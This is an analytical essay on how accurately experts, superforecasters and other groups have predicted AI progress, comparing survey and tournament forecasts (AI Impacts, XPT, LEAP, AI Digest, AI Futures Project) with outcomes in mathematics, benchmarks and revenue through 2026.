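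The evidence for 2025 is also uneven. DeepSeek's model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found and patched real flaws in open-source software. The evidence for the machine learning paper is weaker. A system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI got a paper through peer review, but at a conference workshop, which has lower standards than the conference itself. Driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas, but that is far from automating all truck driving.

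The mathematics rows don't show that the 2016 respondents were generally too pessimistic. By 2026, a forecast of 2050 could have been proved too late but not too early, which is the reverse of the problem with the old predictions of human-level AI. The fairest test uses tasks whose forecast dates have arrived. Of the five in the table, Python programs and school essays came about three years early, poker came roughly on time, and laundry and StarCraft II are late. This agrees with Levermore's result and doesn't support moving every date in the same direction.

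The newer surveys seem at first to show growing pessimism about narrow tasks. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Judging by the dates in the table, the three must be the novel, the Putnam competition and publishable theorems, all of which had been forecast to be more than 30 years away.

Much of the movement towards later dates has a mechanical cause. A task such as folding laundry, with a forecast date of 2022, had to move later once 2022 had passed and AI still couldn't do it. Tasks that AI had already done could also move later, because the organisers kept them in the survey and a gamma curve that starts on the day of the survey can't place its 50% date in the past. For example, the 2023 respondents' 50% date for a good history essay had to fall after October 2023, when students had already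 been using ChatGPT for nearly a year.

### Open problems in mathematics

The last row of the table is the clearest large miss. The question is about a machine given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of a machine solving one by 2050, three years after their date for HLMI.

Those two dates contradict each other, because HLMI requires machines to do every task and so can't arrive before they can do this one. The results of 2026 show that the mathematics date was much too late. Whether a particular proof meets the condition depends on how much people contributed to it.

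In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the result. Checking a finished answer doesn't count as input to it, so this case meets the condition if OpenAI's staff only posed the problem.

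The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, is a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that infinite speeds can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the same article, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea, and the solution arguably fails the condition. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, which Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes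 singularity...* (November 2026). They relied heavily on AI but worked on the problem themselves, so their proof doesn't qualify.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, does not meet the condition because a person helped to find it. Alpöge released the proof in November 2026 after working with Anthropic's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

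A stronger case came in December 2026, when Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. As with the unit distance conjecture, the result meets the condition if nobody steered the model towards the answer.

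OpenAI had already done something close to what the question describes. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three preprints over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). A model that works from a single prompt gets no further human input. If it fully solved even one long-standing problem this way, which is very likely among so many, AI had met the milestone by October 2026 and may have met it in May.

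On that reading, AI took about three years to do something the survey expected to take 27. The respondents had not ruled this out, since they gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and to be consistent should have given this task at least the same chance by then. AI has less fully achieved the task of producing publishable theorems, because that task includes choosing what to prove, and in most of these cases people chose the problems.

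Respondents also changed their minds least about mathematics. Between 2022 and 2023, in the fixed-probabilities answers, the expected wait for AI to write a bestselling novel fell by about six years, while the expected wait for it to produce publishable theorems stayed the same. In 2023 the respondents expected a bestselling novel about 20 years before either publishable theorems or the solution of a long-unsolved mathematical problem. They seem to have revised their forecasts in response to ChatGPT, which wrote impressively but was poor at mathematics.

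AI reached the milestones for the Putnam competition, publishable theorems and open problems sooner than expected because models improved at mathematical reasoning. The three forecasting errors are therefore closer to one error than to three independent ones, and they are weak evidence about whether forecasts for laundry or truck driving are also too late.

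## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, required much more of its participants than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which was short and did not reward accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the tournament and recruited 169 people: 80 *superforecasters*, chosen for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments, and 89 experts on AI or other possible threats to humanity. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). If shared error came mainly from haste or a lack of forecasting skill, it should have been smaller in this group.

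### Four stages, with prizes

Each participant first made forecasts alone, then joined an online team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. In the fourth and final stage, participants revised their forecasts once more. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

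The organisers could reward accuracy directly on questions that would resolve within a few years. For distant events they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. Reciprocal scoring can't penalise a shared error. If everyone gives an event a 5% chance and its real chance is 50%, a participant who predicts that the others will say 5% gets full marks.

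*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. Superforecasters did move towards one another, though. One question asked when a single AI system would be able to do several things, including pass a two-hour Turing test and learn a difficult Atari game. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) reports that the spread of dates fell by 38% among superforecasters during the tournament but rose by 35% among AI experts, only nine of whom answered. The superforecasters' final median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters' convergence is not evidence that they got closer to the truth, and the same was true of the Zurich students who saw one another's estimates.

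The format may have made persuasion harder. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one former participant says they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by then. Another doubts that comment threads suit such complicated subjects. A reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical even of those who signed up.

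### The AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI did better than both groups expected on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

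| Test | What it measures | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving problems from US high-school mathematics contests, with no answers to choose from | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of dozens of school, university and professional subjects, by multiple choice | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of texts several thousand words long, by multiple choice | 20.1% | 43.5% |
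| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance at the yearly world contest for school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) explains how hard the MATH and MMLU benchmarks looked when they were new. In January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the MATH problems, while computer science students solved between 40% and 90%. The students had an hour for 20 problems and no calculator, so the problems are somewhat easier than those scores suggest. On MMLU, guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and a strong human candidate in each subject would score about 90%.

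For a test score, the probabilities in the table presumably mean the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. If forecasts are well calibrated, these probabilities should average about 50% over many questions, because results should exceed the median forecast about half the time. The superforecasters' average is far below that. The experts' figures are also low, but they are weaker evidence of poor calibration, since a result with a 25% chance should happen one time in four.

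Fisher's method gives a rough test of bias by multiplying the four probabilities and calculating how often a well-calibrated group would get a product that small. If the four questions were independent, results as surprising as the superforecasters' would occur less than 1% of the time, and results as surprising as the experts' about 13% of the time, so the evidence of bias is weak for the experts even under that assumption. But better language models raised all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and the evidence of bias in both groups is weaker than these percentages suggest.

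Superforecasters had underestimated the same benchmarks before. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Cotra reports that the superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to be 57% by June 2022, but it was 68%. They expected 13% on MATH and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual score was 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH.

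In mid-2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for the following summer. This time the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. The public crowd on Metaculus was also well calibrated in that round, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), while Hypermind's superforecasters again underestimated progress by the widest margin. Two benchmarks are a small test, but they show that at least one crowd did not share the tendency to underestimate progress.

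### The climate questions

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, cost about $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air, removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

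The participants shared large errors within each subject, but they expected too little progress in AI and too much in direct air capture. If an analyst had seen only the AI results and corrected for a general tendency to expect too little technological progress, the correction would have raised the direct air capture forecasts, which were already far too high.

This doesn't rule out a lasting directional bias within AI, or an opposite one within climate technology. Two climate questions are too few to establish either bias, and their errors may have had a common cause. The two climate technologies both need large investments and a lot of cheap energy, so a rise in financing or energy costs could have held back both.

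The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the specialists more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to be confident about progress in their own field, and not only better knowledge.

### How the two groups compared

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Accuracy was not associated with any particular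 view of extinction risk.

Even though the two groups have different training and habits, their errors can't cancel when both err in the same direction. For green hydrogen, for example, the median of everyone's forecasts had to lie between the two groups' medians of $3.50 and $4.50, so it was at least $3 too low however many people from each group took part. Combining the groups still protects against relying only on the worse one, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which that will be.

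### Better than its members, no better than a trend line

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the past rate of change (trend extrapolation). Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

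One standard deviation is a large improvement. If the participants' accuracy scores were roughly normally distributed, the median forecast was more accurate than about 84% of participants. But this scale compares participants with one another, so it does not measure how much error they had in common.

A crowd can be much more accurate than its members and still less accurate than a trend line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each forecaster has no directional bias and a typical error of 10, and that the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.4. The mean squared error of the average of 30 forecasts is then 100 × (0.4 + 0.6/30) = 42, which is a typical error of about 6.5. (A median behaves similarly.) A trend line with a typical error of 6 would be more accurate than both the individuals and the crowd. Recruiting more forecasters wouldn't change this, because their shared error alone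 is about 6.3.

The same result could arise if forecasters mostly relied on the trend. Suppose each one adjusts the trend line up or down for personal reasons, and the adjustments are mostly noise. The median removes most of that noise and ends up close to the trend line. It is then more accurate than the individual forecasts but adds no information beyond the trend.

Trend extrapolation did well partly because of the choice of questions. Many were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly and steadily. Progress on MATH was much less steady. According to Ajeya Cotra, the best published score was about 7% until 29 June 2022, when a paper on a model called Minerva reported 50%. A trend line drawn the day before would have predicted almost no progress, while one drawn the day after, from 7% in January 2021 to 50%, would have reached 100% in early 2024. The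 success of trend extrapolation over all 38 questions is therefore little evidence that it would have forecast AI better than the participants did.

### Why the forecasts for AI were too low

A popular explanation is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to guess too low when intuitively extrapolating a quantity that keeps multiplying. A quantity that doubles every year, for example, grows 32-fold in five years. In the comments on Cotra's post, Greg Colbourn suggests that experts fail to appreciate rapid exponential growth. Ian Turner adds that experts find it very difficult to adopt a new paradigm, and that they consistently overestimate in transport.

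The tournament gives some reasons to doubt that poor intuition was the main cause. Participants made the opposite mistake about direct air capture, expecting it to grow much faster than it did. Some teams also calculated exponential growth correctly. One question asked how much more efficiently computers would learn to classify images, after a 44-fold improvement in seven years. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, quotes a team that calculated that the same rate would give a further 222-fold improvement over the ten years to 2030. Another team doubted that the trend would last, because such a rate is hard to sustain and "such levels usually revert to the mean".

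Their distrust of extrapolation had some basis, since simply continuing one older trend would have produced badly wrong forecasts. One team observed that this trend, in the cost of the largest AI training run, implied a cost of $0.2 to $1.5 billion in 2021, though GPT-3 had cost only about $4.6 million. By 2023 or 2024, the trend would have reached $200 billion, more than the largest companies' entire budgets.

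The participants' forecasts of spending on the largest AI training runs seem to have been too low. For the largest run of 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. The research group Epoch estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $60 million. Hadshar infers from the participants' forecasts up to 2050 that superforecasters expected spending to grow by roughly 6% to 11% a year. Epoch's range, which extrapolates past trends, is 34% to 91%.

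Forecasters on this question relied on some of the same information and influenced one another, which are two familiar sources of shared error. Two teams cited DeepMind's Chinchilla result, which indicated that large models needed much more training text than they had been getting. Both took it as a reason to expect smaller models or less growth. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Cotra's post, points out that the experts began with much higher cost forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by less. He thinks the experts' forecasts were too low at the start and worse at the end.

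Many participants also relied on slow base rates, giving more weight to the long history of AI than to the past few years. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", according to Hadshar's summary of the arguments about AI timelines. Another team contrasted recent trends with about 75 years of optimistic predictions. But only forecasts that were too early can have been proved wrong so far, so these participants were correcting for an error that nobody had properly measured.

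The superforecasters' long-range answers were even more cautious than their other forecasts implied. Hadshar put their forecasts for spending and efficiency into a model by Epoch, which gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance. For all the experts together, the model gave 65% and the direct answer was 16%. The comparison is loose because the rest of the model came from Epoch and the direct question defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The world economy has never grown that fast, so anyone who started from past growth rates would give a very low probability.

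A third possibility is that one technical advance surprised everyone. This explains the forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad better than those for MATH and MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU when it appeared in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed, but Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had made well-calibrated forecasts for both benchmarks in mid-2022, before anyone outside OpenAI and its partners had seen GPT-4. By then Minerva had already shown how quickly scores could rise. The systems that reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad depended on a later advance, training models to reason at length before answering.

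Of the three explanations, the written reasons best support reliance on slow base rates. The support is indirect, because the quoted reasons come from questions about AI timelines, training costs and efficiency rather than the benchmark questions. Participants also disagreed, and some argued that making models larger would be enough to keep progress going. One team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

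If slow base rates were the main cause, the superforecasters will probably err in the same direction on questions that resolve later, unless they have changed their approach. One such question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and AI experts put it at 9%.

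## Forecasting panels of 2025 and 2026

In 2022, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but a single tournament can't show whether other people would have made the same mistake. By late 2026, several groups recruited in very different ways had forecast AI progress over roughly the same two years. If the error depends on who is asked, these groups' errors should differ in size or direction.

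### An invited panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They recruited 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and more than 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with 16 minutes for the AI Impacts questionnaire.

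The experts disagreed a lot, but their disagreements had little to do with their professions. Of 408 comparisons between the professions' forecasts, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. A panel of economists would therefore have published much the same medians as a panel of computer scientists, and mixing the professions can't have cancelled much error.

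The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with results. Many of the results come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd was a member of the panel and also scored his own predictions.

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
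| Best score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

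Every result is above the forecast or likely to end up above it. However, only the last question has reached its date, and scoring the others early can reveal only forecasts that were too low. Todd notes that most of the panel correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The programming forecast failed fastest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that almost at once. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. A reader of the institute's article points out that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means solving five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more about one time in 20. The question also counts the best score among several models,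 which makes a lucky result more likely, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole miss.

### Slow trends and old baselines

The software-task question uses measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability. The longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, it would have to double about every seven months, close to the average rate for 2019 to 2025.

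Progress had been faster than that since 2024. Two AI Futures Project forecasters estimated the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At those rates, 1.5 hours in April would become roughly 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October considered that on track.

The experts' answers also fit together badly. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 implies that each doubling takes more than three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a much smaller slowdown. (A median can combine different people's views, so perhaps few individuals held both of the experts' positions.)

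Scores at this level are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put one model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the test has few very long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

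An outdated number probably contributed to the low forecast for work done with AI. Murphy and colleagues showed every respondent the same baseline, 2% of US work hours, from an early version of a study. A later version put the figure for November 2024 at about 4.1%. A forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 is double the 2% baseline but implies no growth from 4.1%. The outdated baseline biased the forecasts of all respondents who started from it, whatever their profession.

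### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later. This miss alone doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated.

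The near-term figures are close to what one would expect from the prize's history. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, and at that rate the chance of at least one more solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Many who gave low probabilities cited this record. Some also pointed out that at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the award, so part of their doubt was about the rules and not the mathematics. Many who gave high probabilities cited a statement by the head of DeepMind that a team was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes.

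Superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave similar answers here, so they made much the same error. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel on other questions, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He also reports that over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem. That is four years later than in the 2023 survey of AI authors, so not every group was moving towards earlier dates.

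### Questions about the panel's own opinion

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

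The experts put the probability that the panel agrees at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming that it agrees this century. These years are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Including that chance, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is around 2057.

The panel will resolve the AGI question by a vote. An earlier question used a vote in a more confusing way. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. Murphy and colleagues reported the average prediction for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of that scenario.

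Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 70% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The panelist's average expected vote share is 64.5% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 5%) and the most likely vote share is 90%, neither of which matches the 70% probability. The question didn't make clear which vote share to give. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

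The critics also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress, since it has AI handling about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Anyone who expected less had no lower option to choose. One of the organisers replied that the phrase "best matching" lets the slow scenario cover slower outcomes too.

The panelists' vote in 2030 is a better check on shared error than the reciprocal scoring of 2022, which compared forecasts only with other forecasts made at the time. By 2030 the panelists will have seen what happened. But if they are all slow to recognise AGI, or all interpret the definition too strictly, the vote will still include that error.

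### A group that expected AI soon

The website AI Digest ran an open forecasting survey about 2025, and recruited most of its 421 forecasters through the social network X and a newsletter. They were very different from the LEAP experts. Of the forecasters, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of all the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

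| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional-level cybersecurity exercises | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
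| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group's forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. These mixed errors show little sign of a directional bias.

The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, though. Some answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, and the rest answered afterwards. The median before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high. The news had shifted the forecasts as a group, and the overall median was accurate because the organisers happened to collect answers from both periods.

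Many of the wrong answers came from similar reasoning. Respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these might suggest a model was dangerous. Many also assumed revenue would keep growing two or three times a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion and removed some 40% of the shortfall.

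About a third of the respondents also gave ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, which is much better than the record for physical constants. The revenue ranges did worst, at 58%. The ranges were therefore about the right width on average, but when most respondents made the same mistake on a question, many of their ranges missed the true value together.

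Three further questions with a clear outcome were about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised its rating in all three categories, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

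### Did the error follow the respondents?

In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% at the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected less progress than he did. AI Digest's forecasters had already predicted 40% by the end of 2025 and were right. Todd judges that, over the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This ranking is one participant's reading of a selection of forecasts, and the leaders' statements were less precise than survey answers.

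Nearly all forecasters underestimated revenue. AI Digest's respondents, who expected AI sooner than almost any other group, forecast only about half the true figure for 2025. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the largest company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Surveying more optimistic people would have reduced the errors on benchmarks but left a large error on revenue.

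Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups scored about equally well (p = 0.39). Because people with later dates were about as accurate, the overall accuracy of the forecasts doesn't show that HLMI is on track for the survey's median of 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that one might naively draw that conclusion. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence about HLMI.

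Murphy and colleagues report that the leaders of AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, and that most of the LEAP experts rejected such early dates. The leaders may expect it sooner because they know more about unreleased models, or because people who expect little from AI are less likely to run an AI company. The forecasts alone can't separate these explanations.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

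Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025), have been forecasting the arrival of AGI for years. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows the date by which each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, based mostly on the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Both moved their forecasts about 1.5 years earlier in April 2026, and the last row subtracts that amount.

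| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. They had seen the same progress in the meantime, but they had also influenced each other. Lifland attributes part of a mid-2024 change in his forecast to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland was helping to develop. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

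Lifland's 2060 date also discounted forecasts from people interested in AI safety, because he assumed they tend to expect AI too early. Judging by his later forecasts, he now thinks this correction made his estimate less accurate.

During 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecast dates later by three to four years. Lifland cites corrections to the group's forecasting model, and Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

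In the August update, the group used three methods to forecast when AI could replace human programmers. One was based on time horizons, one on how much AI speeds up coding, and one on revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously confirming their existing views.

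Three months later, the group changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance of AGI, as used in the table, before 2028.

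Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

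Outsiders can't fully check this evidence, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of what METR found most informative. METR also says much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other people who revised their forecasts after the report, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. To the extent that they relied on METR's estimate, their new forecasts share any error in it and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

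### Learning or slow correction?

A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. If someone gives an event a 20% chance today but expects on average to say 30% next year, they have reason to say 30% now. Today's probability p should equal the average of next year's possible probabilities, p = E(p′).

This rule allows many small revisions in one direction. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by some date a 30% chance, and there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough this year. A breakthrough would raise the estimate to 75%, and a year without one would lower it to 25%. The average is still 30% (0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25%), but nine times in ten the forecaster will lower the estimate.

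Large total movements are less common, and the rule limits how often they can happen. If a group of calibrated forecasts all start at 30%, the events will happen in 30% of cases. Among the forecasts that later reach 90%, the events will happen in 90% of cases, so at most a third of the group (0.3/0.9) can ever reach 90%. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of AI matching human intelligence by 2040, and his recent dates suggest he now gives about 90%. A calibrated forecaster could move that far up to a third of the time, in any number of steps, so his record is weak evidence of slow correction.

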